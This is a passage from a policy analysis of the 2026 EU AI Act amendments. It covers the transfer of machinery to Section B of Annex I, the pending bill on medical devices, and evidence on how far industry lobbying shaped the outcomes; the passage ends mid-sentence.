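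heise's *Blockade in Brussels* quoted the Dutch Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak calling the blockade a "coup" by the German wing of the EPP. The article also named Siemens and Bosch as companies that the EPP and Merz wanted to protect from double regulation. This identifies who stood to benefit but is not direct evidence that either company caused the deadlock.

VDMA complained about the negotiations in a short position paper, saying that "complicated new provisions" now burdened the plan to move machinery and that real simplification seemed increasingly out of reach. It said it would rather keep the original rules than accept a "halfway solution", which might cause more confusion than it removed. In PlasticPortal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy in the implementation*, VDMA's deputy executive director, Hartmut Rauen, called the omnibus the last chance to avert "burdensome double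 regulation" of AI in machinery.

### The deal on machinery

The negotiators met again on Wednesday 6 May, sooner than observers had expected. Just before the meeting, the chief executives of Airbus, ASML, Ericsson, Mistral AI, Nokia, SAP and Siemens published an open letter. heise's *Wake-up call from industry* reported that they wanted companies to be able to develop industrial AI without overlapping requirements. They also asked for changes to competition and merger law, so their appeal was broader than the machinery makers'. The letter came six weeks after Parliament voted to empty Section A, so it cannot explain that vote, but it may have added to the pressure for a deal.

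The negotiators reached an agreement that night and announced it on 7 May. The Parliament had asked to move all twelve laws to Section B, but only machinery would move. In return for keeping the other eleven in Section A, the Council accepted a mechanism that would let the Commission later reduce AI Act duties for the sectors they cover.

DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) called the result a major win for manufacturers and regretted that medical devices had been left out. It estimated that the change would save a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in duplicated first-year costs. That estimate is uncertain because the agreement also requires the Commission to write most of the AI requirements into machinery law. The actual saving depends on how much of the work was duplicated.

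BEUC, the European consumer organisation, criticised the machinery exception for weakening consumer protection. It also objected to giving the Commission a back door for further deregulation, Koever (2026) reports in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*.

The rest of the procedure was quick. The ambassadors confirmed the text on 13 May, according to the Council of the EU's *Letter sent to the European Parliament* (2026). The European Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, many more than in March. The Council approved it on 29 June. The EU published the regulation on 24 July, and it entered into force three days later.

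### What moving to Section B changes

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moves machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. In the preamble, lawmakers justify this by the "specific nature of machinery and the machinery sector" and by possible overlaps between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. They do not explain how machinery differs from lifts or pressure equipment, which stayed in Section A. They also state that the AI Act complements the product laws in Annex I "without duplicating them", which is hard to reconcile with the concern about overlaps. The negotiating history explains the choice of machinery better than the preamble does.

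Under the new Article 2(2), high-risk AI in Section B products is subject only to Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112. Compared with the 2024 text, this adds three articles:

- Article 60a lets member states allow tests of these systems in real-world conditions. A country that does so must first set detailed rules and notify the Commission.
- Article 110 adds the AI Act to the EU law on collective legal actions by consumers.
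- Article 111 contains the transitional rules for systems already on the market.

The requirements on data, oversight and accuracy now have to be set through the Machinery Regulation. The provisions on regulatory sandboxes, where companies test new AI under an authority's supervision, apply only once that regulation includes the AI requirements.

### The duty to add AI requirements

Lawmakers gave the Commission a stricter instruction for machinery than for cars. The Commission only has to take the AI requirements into account for cars, and it has no deadline. For machinery, it must adopt delegated acts that add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, which contains the essential health and safety requirements. The acts must ensure a level of protection consistent with the AI Act and must apply by 2 August 2028, when the high-risk duties begin for products still in Section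 A. If the Commission is late, machinery could go without the added AI requirements for a period after that date.

The Parliament and the Council have two months to object to each delegated act and can extend this by another two. Either institution can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts.

The amending regulation lists the parts of the AI Act that the Commission must reflect in machinery law. The table compares these parts with the main provisions that the regulation does not list.

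| AI Act provision | Subject | Must machinery law reflect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 8 to 15 (Chapter III, Section 2) | Risk management, data, documentation, logging, instructions, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Yes |
| Article 17 | Quality management system | Yes |
| Article 19 | Keeping automatically generated logs | Yes |
| Article 72 | Monitoring after sale | Yes |
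| Article 73 | Reporting serious incidents | Yes |
| Articles 16, 18, 20 and 21 | General duties of providers, keeping documents, corrective action, cooperation with authorities | Not named |
| Articles 22 to 24 | Authorised representatives, importers and distributors | Not named |
| Article 25 | Responsibilities along the supply chain, including suppliers of AI models | Not named |
| Article 26 | Duties of deployers, the organisations that use the system | Not named |
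| Articles 43, 47 and 48 | Conformity assessment, declaration of conformity and CE mark | Not named |
| Article 99 | Fines | Not named |

Many of the omissions have little practical effect because the Machinery Regulation has its own rules on the same subjects. It already requires manufacturers to keep technical documentation, correct unsafe products and issue a declaration of conformity, and it also places duties on importers and distributors.

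Two omissions matter more. Article 25 requires a company that supplies an AI model or component for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. A machine builder that buys a vision model could still negotiate this in a contract, but the AI Act would give it no right to insist on it. Article 26 places duties on users, whereas the Machinery Regulation mainly covers the design and sale of machines. General workplace safety law includes some of the same duties, such as training operators.

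The list also leaves the Commission some discretion. The Commission must reflect the "relevant" requirements and add them as "health and safety requirements". This wording suits a rule on robustness, but it is less clear how the Commission would use it for the AI Act's requirements on discrimination and other fundamental rights, or for a quality management system, which is a duty on the company rather than a property of the machine.

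### Which standards manufacturers can use

The Commission will also need new harmonised standards for AI in machinery, which could take years. Until it publishes references to such standards or adopts substitute specifications, manufacturers can use the standards written for the AI Act. If a machine's high-risk AI system follows those standards, it is presumed to meet the AI requirements in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation.

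This interim rule reduces the waste from changing the rules so late. Companies that have prepared for the AI Act's standards can continue, and the standards organisations do not have to start again for machinery. But the rule depends on the AI Act's standards, which are behind schedule.

The Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements apply from January 2027 whether a machine's control system uses a neural network or conventional software, so manufacturers will have AI-related duties before August 2028. Taylor Wessing (2026) advised machinery makers to carry out risk assessments even without harmonised standards. It recommended basing these assessments on current technical standards and also considering the state of science and technology to avoid liability.

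### A partial route out for the other sectors

A new provision, Article 2(13), covers the eleven laws that remain in Section A. It allows the Commission to limit specific AI Act duties for particular high-risk systems if the sector law gives equivalent or higher protection of health, safety or fundamental rights and the limitation does not reduce the AI Act's overall level of protection. The Commission must adopt delegated acts under this provision by 2 August 2027, a year before the duties for these products begin. The Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, extendable by another three.

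The Commission can use this power for Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. These include the requirements on data, oversight and accuracy, and most duties of providers, importers and distributors. It cannot use the power for Articles 72 and 73, which cover monitoring after sale and incident reporting.

Germany's *lex specialis* rule would have applied automatically, so a manufacturer could have decided for itself that its sector law had a provision with the same objective and relied on that provision. Under Article 2(13), the manufacturer must wait for the Commission to identify the systems and duties concerned. The test is the level of protection rather than the objective, which is closer to Spain's condition. Companies have less control under this approach, but it is harder for them to use a vague sector rule to avoid a detailed AI requirement.

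BEUC is partly right to call the mechanism a back door, because the Commission can reduce duties without a new legislative procedure. But the Commission cannot lawfully use it to move an entire product law to Section B, and a court could annul a delegated act that lowered the level of protection. How far the Commission reduces duties will depend largely on how strictly it interprets "equivalent".

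### A narrower definition of "safety component"

Lawmakers also changed the definition of "safety component" for all sectors. They argued that the 2024 definition was unclear and could classify more AI as high-risk than the risks justified. The new definition ties a component's safety function to its intended purpose. According to the preamble, an AI system does not have a safety function just because it is part of a regulated product.

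Lawmakers kept the alternative test based on failure, so the change is smaller than it looks. Under Article 6(1b), a system that only improves performance still qualifies if a fault in it could injure someone.

The Act is inconsistent about damage to property. The definition in Article 3 includes components whose failure endangers property, but Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. Suppose a manufacturer uses AI to speed up a packaging machine, and a fault could wreck the machine but not hurt anyone. The system would meet the definition in Article 3, but the exclusion in Article 6(1a) for performance optimisation and similar uses appears to apply. The specific exclusion probably prevails, since lawmakers added it to narrow the category.

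Germany had asked for the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation to use the same terms, but they still define "safety component" differently. In the Machinery Regulation it is something sold separately, while in the AI Act it can be software that a manufacturer builds into its own machine and never sells alone.

### Is AI in machinery still high-risk?

BDI's claim that AI systems in machinery are no longer automatically high-risk is wrong if taken literally. Under the new Article 2(2), Section B products are still subject to Article 6(1), so a system that meets its two conditions is still classified as high-risk. The Commission's new duty also depends on this classification, because the delegated acts must cover AI systems "classified as high-risk pursuant to Article 6(1)" and would have nothing to regulate if machinery had lost it.

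The claim is closer to the truth about the consequences, because for machinery the classification now only determines which systems the Commission must cover in its delegated acts.

Even before the amendment, AI in a machine was high-risk only if both conditions in Article 6(1) held. The narrower definition may now take some systems out of the high-risk category, but it also applies to lifts and toys and did not depend on moving machinery out of the main rules.

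### An example: a forklift that brakes for people

Suppose a company makes a warehouse forklift. A camera feeds images to a neural network, which recognises people in the forklift's path and triggers the emergency brake. The company trained the network itself and froze it before sale.

An ordinary forklift does not normally need assessment by a notified body. The braking system is a safety component because it is meant to prevent injuries, so whether it is high-risk depends on whether the Machinery Regulation requires a notified body to assess it. That again depends on what "self-evolving" means. If the term covers only systems that learn after sale, the frozen network does not require this assessment and is not high-risk. The move to Section B then does not change the network's classification or whether the high-risk duties apply to it.

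If the term also covers behaviour that developed during training, a notified body must assess the braking system and Article 6(1) makes it high-risk. The table shows how its treatment would then differ.

| | If machinery had stayed in Section A | After the move to Section B |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | High-risk | High-risk |
| Requirements | AI Act and Machinery Regulation | Machinery Regulation, including AI requirements added by the Commission |
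| Outside assessment | Notified body checks the system against both laws | Notified body checks the system against machinery law |
| Duties of the warehouse operator | AI Act duties on oversight, monitoring and informing workers | Workplace safety law, but no AI Act duties for high-risk systems |
| Fines for breaching the AI requirements | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover under the AI Act | Penalties that each member state sets for breaches of machinery law |

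If nearly all the training images show people standing upright in high-visibility vests, the network might fail to recognise someone kneeling to pick up a box, or a visitor in dark clothes. Under the AI Act, the manufacturer would have had to check whether its data adequately represented the people and conditions the truck would encounter. The Machinery Regulation already requires the manufacturer to assess the risk that the truck hits someone, which should lead a careful one to test the same cases. But an explicit requirement to examine the data will apply only once the Commission has added one.

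As a deployer under Article 26, the warehouse operator would also have had to inform workers before using the system, monitor how it worked and assign competent people to oversee it. After the move, the operator still has general duties to provide safe equipment and training, but the Commission does not have to add the AI-specific duties to machinery law.

The move could make the rules stricter for the manufacturer in one respect. If machinery had stayed in Section A, a forklift model first sold in 2027 could have remained exempt from the AI Act's high-risk duties as long as its design did not change significantly. But under product law, each individual machine normally has to meet the requirements in force when the manufacturer first puts it on the market. A forklift of that model sold in September 2028 might therefore have to meet the new AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation, unless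 the Commission includes a similar exemption in its delegated acts.

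## Why medical devices stayed in and the second attempt to move them

Makers of medical devices wanted the same transfer as machine builders, and in March 2026 the Parliament voted to give it to them, but the deal in May left devices in Section A. The Commission had also proposed the move in a separate bill to revise the device laws. That bill is now before the Parliament and the Council.

The Medical Devices Regulation covers products ranging from syringes and wheelchairs to pacemakers and diagnostic software. A companion regulation covers in vitro diagnostics, which are tests on samples from the body, such as HIV tests. Both laws require a notified body to assess most products above the lowest risk class, so a large share of medical AI meets the conditions of Article 6(1).

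### From complaints about overlap to a demand for transfer

While the AI Act was still a draft, the medical technology associations mainly complained about conflicts between laws. According to Citeline's *Industry Welcomes Changes To EU AI Act, But Fears Of Overlap Remain*, MedTech Europe and COCIR thought the latest amendments improved the draft for devices, but warned that it could still conflict with the device laws.

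Official guidance can address part of that complaint. In June 2025 the authorities issued *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), the Medical Device Coordination Group's answers to common questions about how the laws fit together. Two groups of national representatives endorsed it, one for devices and one for the AI Act. But guidance can only explain duties, so manufacturers still had to follow both laws.

By the time of the omnibus talks, the associations wanted the AI Act to stop applying directly to medical devices. MedTech Europe (2026) wrote in June that it had argued for a sectoral approach "from the very beginning", which in context seems to mean the beginning of the omnibus, not of the AI Act.

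BVMed, the German medical technology association, made the most specific version of the request in its March position paper, *AI Omnibus and MDR Revision* (2026). It supported moving the Medical Devices Regulation to Section B and wanted lawmakers to add only the AI requirements that the regulation did not already cover. It also asked for an adjustment period of at least 24 months. BVMed complained that manufacturers could not plan their certification, because the harmonised standards were unfinished and no notified bodies had authorisation under the AI Act. It warned that safe, established devices could disappear from the European market as a result.

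BVMed based this warning on the industry's recent experience. When the Medical Devices Regulation took effect in May 2021, very few notified bodies could certify products under it, and lawmakers later extended the transition for older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on risk class. Some companies will therefore still be moving old products to the new device law when the AI Act's duties begin in August 2028. Manufacturers distrust a second certification regime because of this experience, although most of it so far comes from device law.

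### Two bills with different answers

The omnibus proposal of 19 November 2025 kept medical devices in Section A. According to *Digital Omnibus and AI Act updates* by the law firm DLA Piper, the proposal would have confirmed that a device's AI assessment follows the procedures in the device laws. It would also have let manufacturers test high-risk devices in real-world conditions before sale.

Less than four weeks later, on 16 December, the Commission proposed taking the same products out of the Act's main rules. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), COM(2025) 1023, is mostly about other matters, such as certificates, clinical evidence and notified bodies' fees. In the preamble, the Commission justifies the move to Section B by arguing that applying the laws in parallel could create overlapping requirements and "stifle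 innovation".

The Commission did no impact assessment for this bill, arguing that it consisted of targeted simplifications with "no viable alternatives". This argument is hard to accept for the AI provision, because the Commission had just proposed an alternative in the omnibus. The Commission estimated that the measures it could quantify would save more than €3 billion a year. That figure is for the whole package and does not show how much the move to Section B would save.

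Companies and business associations made 260 of the 427 valid submissions to the consultation before the bill, and a consumer organisation made one. The Commission reported that respondents supported more consistency between device law and other EU legislation, including on AI. That is a weaker request than moving devices to Section B, so the consultation does not explain why the Commission chose to move them.

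The two bills also went to different people. In the Parliament, the internal market and civil liberties committees handled the omnibus, while the public health committee (SANT) leads on the device bill, with Oliver Schenk, a German EPP member, as rapporteur. In the Council, health ministers handle the device bill.

### How the device bill would carry over AI requirements

Article 4 of the bill amends the AI Act by moving the two device regulations from Section A to Section B. Article 2(2) of the Act would then exempt high-risk AI in devices from nearly all of the Act, as it does for cars.

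The Commission could put AI requirements back through device law in three ways:

- It could adopt delegated acts under a new Article 5(7) of the Medical Devices Regulation. These could change the general safety and performance requirements in the regulation's first annex, which are its version of essential requirements.
- It could adopt implementing acts under the existing Article 5(6), which clarify how to apply those requirements in practice.
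- It could adopt common specifications under Article 9, which are detailed technical rules for cases where harmonised standards are missing or inadequate.

Article 5(7), which does not mention AI, would let the Commission adapt the requirements to scientific, technical or international developments, or add requirements for "emerging risks or technologies". Under a new Article 5(8), whenever the Commission uses one of the three instruments for devices with high-risk AI, it "shall take into account" Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, which contains the main high-risk requirements.

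The preamble says the Commission "may" lay down AI requirements "where needed", so it could lawfully decide that device law was already sufficient and add nothing. It would have to consider the AI Act's requirements only if it acted, and even then it could depart from them.

Lawmakers later gave the Commission much firmer instructions for machinery.

| | Machinery, as adopted in July 2026 | Medical devices, as proposed in December 2025 |
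|---|---|---|
| Must the Commission add AI requirements? | Yes | No, it may do so where needed |
| Deadline | Requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 | None |
| Relation to the AI Act | Level of protection must be consistent with it | Commission takes its requirements into account |
| Parts of the AI Act covered | Articles 8 to 15, 17, 19, 72 and 73 | Articles 8 to 15 |

Some of the missing articles matter less for devices, because device law already has extensive rules on quality management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. But the bill would loosen some of these rules. In *Vorschlag für eine Verordnung zur Änderung der Verordnungen (EU) 2017/745* (2026), the German chambers of commerce (DIHK) welcomed the plan to delete the detailed list of what a device maker's quality management system must contain.

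The Commission's bill would write cybersecurity explicitly into the general safety and performance requirements, so manufacturers would face a new requirement without a further act. The Commission could have done the same for data quality or human oversight, but left them for later.

Notified bodies that assess high-risk AI would still have to meet the independence and competence requirements in four paragraphs of Article 31 of the AI Act, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. They would need staff who understand AI, but until the Commission acted, they would assess products only against the general requirements of device law.

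The bill could also make less medical software high-risk by changing the classification rules to put some software in a lower risk class. A program that dropped to class I would normally no longer need a notified body, so it would not be high-risk even if lawmakers kept devices in Section A. Notified bodies would still assess devices in classes IIa and IIb, but they would examine fewer products in detail, often assessing one representative device for a whole category.

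The German Medical Association (2026), which represents doctors, objected to the order of these steps. It wanted specific rules on AI in devices to be in force before the transfer took effect, and warned that a gap between the two would make patients less safe. It also wanted rules on how AI systems are deployed. Article 5(8) does not refer to the AI Act's duties for deployers, so hospitals would lose those duties, and no replacement is planned.

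### Parliament supports the move and the Council refuses

In the omnibus talks, members of the Parliament wanted to go further than the Commission's first bill by deleting Section A, which would have moved medical devices along with machinery, toys, lifts and the other products listed there. *Medical AI at risk*, by the advocacy group Health Action International, urged members to reject the plan. It argued that medical AI would keep its "high-risk" label but lose the safeguards that gave the label meaning.

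Supporters described the result of the 26 March plenary vote differently. The European Parliament announced that AI Act obligations could be "less stringent" for products already under sectoral laws, and gave medical devices as its first example. MedTech Europe wrote in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* that the Parliament had chosen not to weaken the high-risk requirements for devices, and that the safeguards on human oversight, data and logging would "remain intact", which would have been true only if device law had taken them over.

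MedTech Europe gave the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer. It argued that a separate conformity pathway for the AI would duplicate checks the software's maker already undergoes. But the AI Act does not require a separate pathway, since the AI checks are part of the device procedure. Transferring medical devices would have had more effect on the requirements themselves and on which institution could change them.

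Medical Device Network quoted one commentator who welcomed the Parliament's vote and said many had thought such a change unlikely. He saw a "major caveat", since it was unclear when or whether the change would become law.

BVMed was more optimistic, writing in March that all three institutions had taken steps towards a sector-first approach. For the member states, it cited a joint statement by the "Friends of Industry", a group of governments that had asked for clarification of how the AI Act and sectoral laws interact for industrial AI. That request fell well short of a call to move medical devices, and the Council's negotiating mandate that month left the device laws in Section A.

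The associations tried to persuade the governments. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026), published on 7 May, hours after the agreement, says that MedTech Europe, COCIR and DIGITALEUROPE jointly approached Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and the member states' ambassadors. It explains the failure by saying that the Parliament supported full integration into sectoral law but the Council's position prevailed, and that industrial AI won an exemption after "sustained pressure from Germany" while medical devices did not.

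This account fits the talks, in which Chancellor Merz campaigned publicly for industrial AI while the Council resisted moving any of the Section A laws. But it explains why devices stayed in less well than why machinery got out, since Germany also has a large medical technology industry. The pending device bill may have made it easier to leave devices out of the deal, because negotiators could expect health ministers and the SANT committee to deal with them later. MedTech Europe does not give this reason in its account, and there is no direct evidence that it influenced the negotiators.

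Device makers got some concessions, including the delay to August 2028 and the possibility of limiting overlapping duties under Article 2(13). The original date for AI in products was August 2027, as BVMed's paper says, although MedTech Europe wrote in June that the delay ran from August 2026.

The narrower definition of "safety component" helps medical device makers less than it helps machine builders. Diagnostic software is usually a medical device itself, so its classification does not depend on that definition. The change matters mainly for AI inside a larger device, such as a program that controls the dose in an infusion pump.

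### The device bill moves forward

The May agreement settled the question for the law as amended by the omnibus, but the negotiators had no power to withdraw the Commission's other bill, the device law revision, and its article on the AI Act was still pending. Several law firms nevertheless treated the matter as closed. Gleiss Lutz wrote that the broad exemption proposed in December would "not be implemented", and Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* called the question "settled". MedTech Europe immediately recognised that the other bill still mattered. In its statement on 7 May, it called the revision "the critical vehicle" for its demands and asked supporters to contact their governments.

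National officials began going through the bill article by article on 23 March, three days before the Parliament voted on the omnibus, and had nearly finished a first reading by June. The Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report dated 5 June, says that "several delegations" supported creating a single framework for AI in medical devices by limiting the AI Act's application. Some also wanted to complement the Commission's proposed powers to set AI requirements for the sector.

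The report does not name the governments that supported the change or give their number, so it does not show that the Council has reversed its position. They may also have been in the minority during the omnibus talks. The report does show that the idea had support among officials working on health a month after the Council refused it in those talks.

Governments disagreed about how much discretion to give the Commission. According to the same report, delegations questioned several of the new powers to amend annexes and requirements by delegated act, and the powers were under legal scrutiny. Article 5(7), the main instrument for bringing AI requirements into device law, fits this description. If the Council moved devices to Section B but deleted or narrowed that power, the Commission would have fewer ways to replace the AI Act's requirements. Governments could avoid this by writing the requirements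 into the device laws themselves, or by giving the Commission a narrow power with a duty to use it, as they did for machinery.

Agence Europe's *EU Council continues work on simplifying rules on medical devices* reported that health ministers took note of the progress report in Luxembourg on 16 June. On the same day, the Parliament gave final approval to the omnibus, which kept devices in Section A.

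Schenk's draft report for the SANT committee had come out by early July. In *Medizinprodukte-Verordnung* (2026), the industry association Pharma Deutschland welcomed numerous improvements in it and said the revision was on the right track. At the end of July, DIHK asked for the reform to be adopted quickly. It said that the AI Act added complexity and overlapping rules for medical software, and suggested fast-track certification for AI applications.

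The strongest public opposition in Germany came from TÜV-Verband, the association of the TÜV testing companies, which timed its warning to a meeting of EU health ministers in September. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), it objects to a "sector exit" of medical devices from the AI Act alongside the device law reform, and asks how politicians can call for AI testing while deleting AI rules. TÜV companies have a commercial interest because they work as notified bodies, and the bill would reduce the number of checks they carry out. Their interest in the AI Act is less clear, since they would still assess devices after the transfer, though against fewer explicit AI requirements.

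### The committee vote in December

Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reported on 3 December 2026 that the SANT committee had adopted its position that day. The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society wrote in *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* that the position largely retained the Commission's proposal, with some changes. TÜV-Verband warned the same day that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients.

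Together these accounts, a summary and a critic's press release, suggest that the committee kept the move to Section B. They do not establish the committee's exact wording on AI, or whether members accepted the Commission's "take into account" formula or added a deadline and a duty to act. The difference is important because the Parliament had agreed to both a deadline and a duty to act for machinery only months earlier.

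The bill is still far from becoming law. In June the Parliament was aiming for a plenary vote on its position in early 2027. The Council also needs a common position before the two can negotiate a final text, and in June its officials thought the proposal needed much more work. Devices remain in Section A until both adopt the bill.

The timing makes planning difficult for companies like the maker of the mammogram software. If the transfer becomes law before 2 August 2028, the AI Act's high-risk duties may never apply directly to its program. If negotiations take longer, the duties will apply until the transfer takes effect. The Commission must also decide by August 2027 which duties to limit under Article 2(13), but those decisions would no longer matter for devices if the device laws later left Section A. The company's notified body must apply for designation under an Act that may soon stop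 applying to most of its work on devices.

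## How far lobbying explains the outcomes

The car, machinery and medical device industries all lobbied for AI to come under their own product laws. By July 2026, cars and machinery were outside the AI Act's main rules, but medical devices were still covered by them. The claim that lobbying explains these results can mean three things, and each needs different evidence.

- Associations asked for what they got. Position papers that predate the legal text can establish this.
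- They would not have got it without asking. This needs a comparison with similar products whose makers had less support, or records of why officials decided as they did.
- They shaped the form of the result. This needs details in the law that match an industry's own drafting and that officials would probably not have written anyway.

Researchers and campaign groups have mostly studied what companies wanted and how often they met officials. Their work is good evidence of what companies asked for, but much weaker evidence that lobbying changed the outcome.

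### What organisations wanted in 2020

The consultation on the Commission's White Paper recorded what organisations wanted before a draft law existed. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, analysed 505 of the 1,216 responses, leaving out those from private citizens, organisations outside the EU and respondents who did not identify themselves. Companies and business associations sent 201 of the 505.

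The researchers averaged each respondent's answers to six questions about the importance of mandatory requirements, such as those on training data, record-keeping and human oversight. On a scale from 1 to 5, the estimated score was 4.18 for businesses, 4.54 for academic institutions and 4.72 for NGOs. Businesses therefore wanted laxer rules than the other groups but still considered the requirements important. Tech companies did not differ measurably from other businesses. The gap between businesses and everyone else was wider in countries with a stronger commercial AI sector.

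These scores fit the car suppliers' position at the time, which was to accept requirements for high-risk AI if they were made part of type approval. But none of the six questions was about which law should contain the requirements, so the scores don't measure support for the sectoral route. Only 22 of the 201 business respondents came from manufacturing and industry. Tallberg and colleagues also did not test whether the Commission acted on the preferences they measured.

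### Meetings and money

In *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory investigated lobbying on the AI Act after the Commission had published its proposal. The group combined documents from freedom of information requests with data on the Parliament's meetings. According to PYMNTS, it counted at least 565 meetings on the Act between members of the Parliament and business interests. The group focused mainly on large technology companies.

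Business has had even more access since the current Commission took office in December 2024. The Good Lobby's *Who gets access to the EU Commission* (2026) reports that companies accounted for 40% of meetings with Commissioners' personal staff in 2025 and trade associations for 29%. NGOs accounted for 16%, down from 22% under the previous Commission. According to Table.Media's *Lobby contacts* (2026), Airbus had more of these meetings than any other company.

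The imbalance was greater for the EU's simplification programme, which included the Digital Omnibus. The Good Lobby's *How do corporate lobby groups shape the EU agenda* (2026) cites a Corporate Europe Observatory count of the 2025 meetings held by the 13 Commissioners involved. Of these meetings, 84% were with business groups and 7.8% were with civil society organisations.

Few of these figures are specific to AI. Euronews' *Who has the Commission had meetings with* (2025) reports that lobbyists held 5,813 meetings with the Commission between December 2024 and 7 April 2025, and that 492, about 8%, mentioned digital policy. Transparency International EU's *New data, more corporate access* lists the car industry among the sectors that dominated the top of the ranking, but car companies also had emissions rules and trade to discuss.

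The best evidence on access to the omnibus itself comes from five "reality check" workshops that the Commission held in September 2025. Vranken, of Corporate Europe Observatory, asked the Commission for the attendance lists, and LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) reports that 114 of the 138 attendees were companies and 9 were civil society organisations. According to a Council of the EU presentation, other channels for input included three public consultations and a panel of small companies.

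Despite all this contact with business, the Commission's November proposal left machinery in Section A, which was not what machine builders wanted. They made their gains later, in the Parliament and the Council, where lobbying data are harder to compare.

Spending figures are even less informative. LobbyControl found that the 173 biggest industry lobbyists in the EU's transparency register declare spending about €382 million a year, 49% more than the same organisations declared in 2020. The tech industry declares the most, at €73 million. The report also has chapters on finance, energy, chemicals and general business groups, but none on cars, machinery or medical technology.

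Data on individual companies' lobbying spending give little support to the idea that spending determined the results. LobbyFacts' *Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft* (2024) lists spending of €2.75 million to €3 million for 2023, and LobbyFacts' *Siemens AG (SAG)* lists €2.5 million to €2.75 million for 2019–20. The two companies spent similar amounts, though in different years, yet Siemens got its exemption five years after the carmakers. Each figure covers everything the company lobbied on, not only the AI Act.

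Registration is voluntary and the data contain large errors. After Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained about suspect entries in 2025, corrections to the register totalled €47.7 million. Only €2.45 million of this was spending that companies had left out. The rest came from overstated amounts and removed entries.

### Comparing lobby papers with the law

Another approach is to compare lobby papers with legal drafts. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) does this for the Commission's two omnibus proposals on digital law. According to The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026), seven of the eight changes it examines align closely with the positions of large tech companies and their associations.

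Three of the changes concern the AI Act. They delay the duties for high-risk systems, end a registration requirement, and allow wider use of sensitive data to correct bias. The analysis does not cover machinery or the two lists in Annex I.

Comparing what lobbyists requested with what happened cannot by itself show whether lobbying caused the delay to the high-risk duties. DIGITALEUROPE had asked for these duties to start at least 12 months after the harmonised standards were published, and the Commission then proposed a delay. But the standards were late, and even without lobbying the Commission would have had to decide what companies should do without them.

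A fair test of lobbying's influence would also count the requests that failed. In *The Data Act* (2026), a position paper dated 22 June, Siemens asked lawmakers to exempt dealings between businesses from an EU law on sharing product data. It complained that the Commission's omnibus proposal "does not address industry concerns" about that law. Six weeks earlier, a deal had taken machinery out of the AI Act's main rules. Siemens had the same contacts and made much the same argument about competitiveness in both cases, but it was getting what it wanted only on the AI Act.

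Some academics have studied the subject in terms of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains so much influence over its regulators that they serve its interests instead of the public's. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 ways this can happen and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common kinds were attempts to influence public debate and to get around existing law.

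How often lobbying appeared depended heavily on how Birhane and colleagues chose the articles. It appeared in 40% of the 25 articles they took from a collection shared among experts, but in only 3% of the 75 Reuters articles they sampled more systematically. The two people who coded each article initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 and settled the rest by discussion. The researchers did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. They studied the large AI companies, and their Reuters sample ends in March 2025, before the campaign on machinery.

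In an interview study by Wei and colleagues, policy experts described tactics such as setting the agenda and managing information. Interviews can uncover influence that leaves no public record. But experts may give too much credit to a campaign they have heard a lot about, and they can't observe what would have happened without it.

### Three industries compared

None of these studies examines why one product law moved and another stayed. Comparing the three industries is more useful, although three cases are too few to isolate a cause.

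| | Cars | Machinery | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of product law | Old Approach, with type approval | New Legislative Framework | New Legislative Framework |
| Commission's AI Act proposal, 2021 | Outside the main rules | Inside | Inside |
| Parliament's position, March 2026 | Already outside | Move to Section B | Move to Section B |
| Government support | None needed in 2026 | German chancellor campaigned for industrial AI | Several governments supported limiting the AI Act's role, in talks on the separate device bill |
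| Result in July 2026 | Outside | Outside, but the Commission must add AI requirements | Inside, with a separate bill pending |

Cars would probably have received special treatment even if the industry had not lobbied, because the AI Act's assessment procedure did not fit vehicle type approval. Lobbying more plausibly explains the breadth of the exemption, although the exemption went further than the car suppliers' published requests.

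The law on machinery follows the same template as the laws on lifts and pressure equipment, which stayed in Section A, so inherited legal categories can't explain why machinery was treated differently.

Machinery companies had also complained before without getting this result. While lawmakers were negotiating the original Act, more than 160 executives signed an open letter warning of high compliance costs and disproportionate liability risks. According to *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025), the signatories came from companies including Siemens, Renault and Airbus. The 2024 Act still put machinery in Section A. In June 2024, VDMA said in the German lobby register that it supported harmonised European rules on AI because they would avoid a patchwork of national ones.

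The medical technology industry's requests changed too. In July 2025 the German association BVMed wrote to the economics ministry on behalf of several health technology associations (*Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der EU-Kommission zu Hochrisiko-KI-Systemen*, 2025). It asked for guidance on how the laws fit together, a way for makers of low-risk devices to assess themselves while standards are missing, and an exception for products whose AI demonstrably poses little risk. It did not ask for devices to move to Section B. Five months later the Commission went much further than BVMed's requests and proposed moving devices out of the main rules altogether. Other associations may have asked for the move earlier, but BVMed's letter is a reason to doubt that the Commission was simply doing what the industry told it.

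### Why machinery and not medical devices?

Three common explanations for the 2026 changes apply equally to machinery and medical devices:

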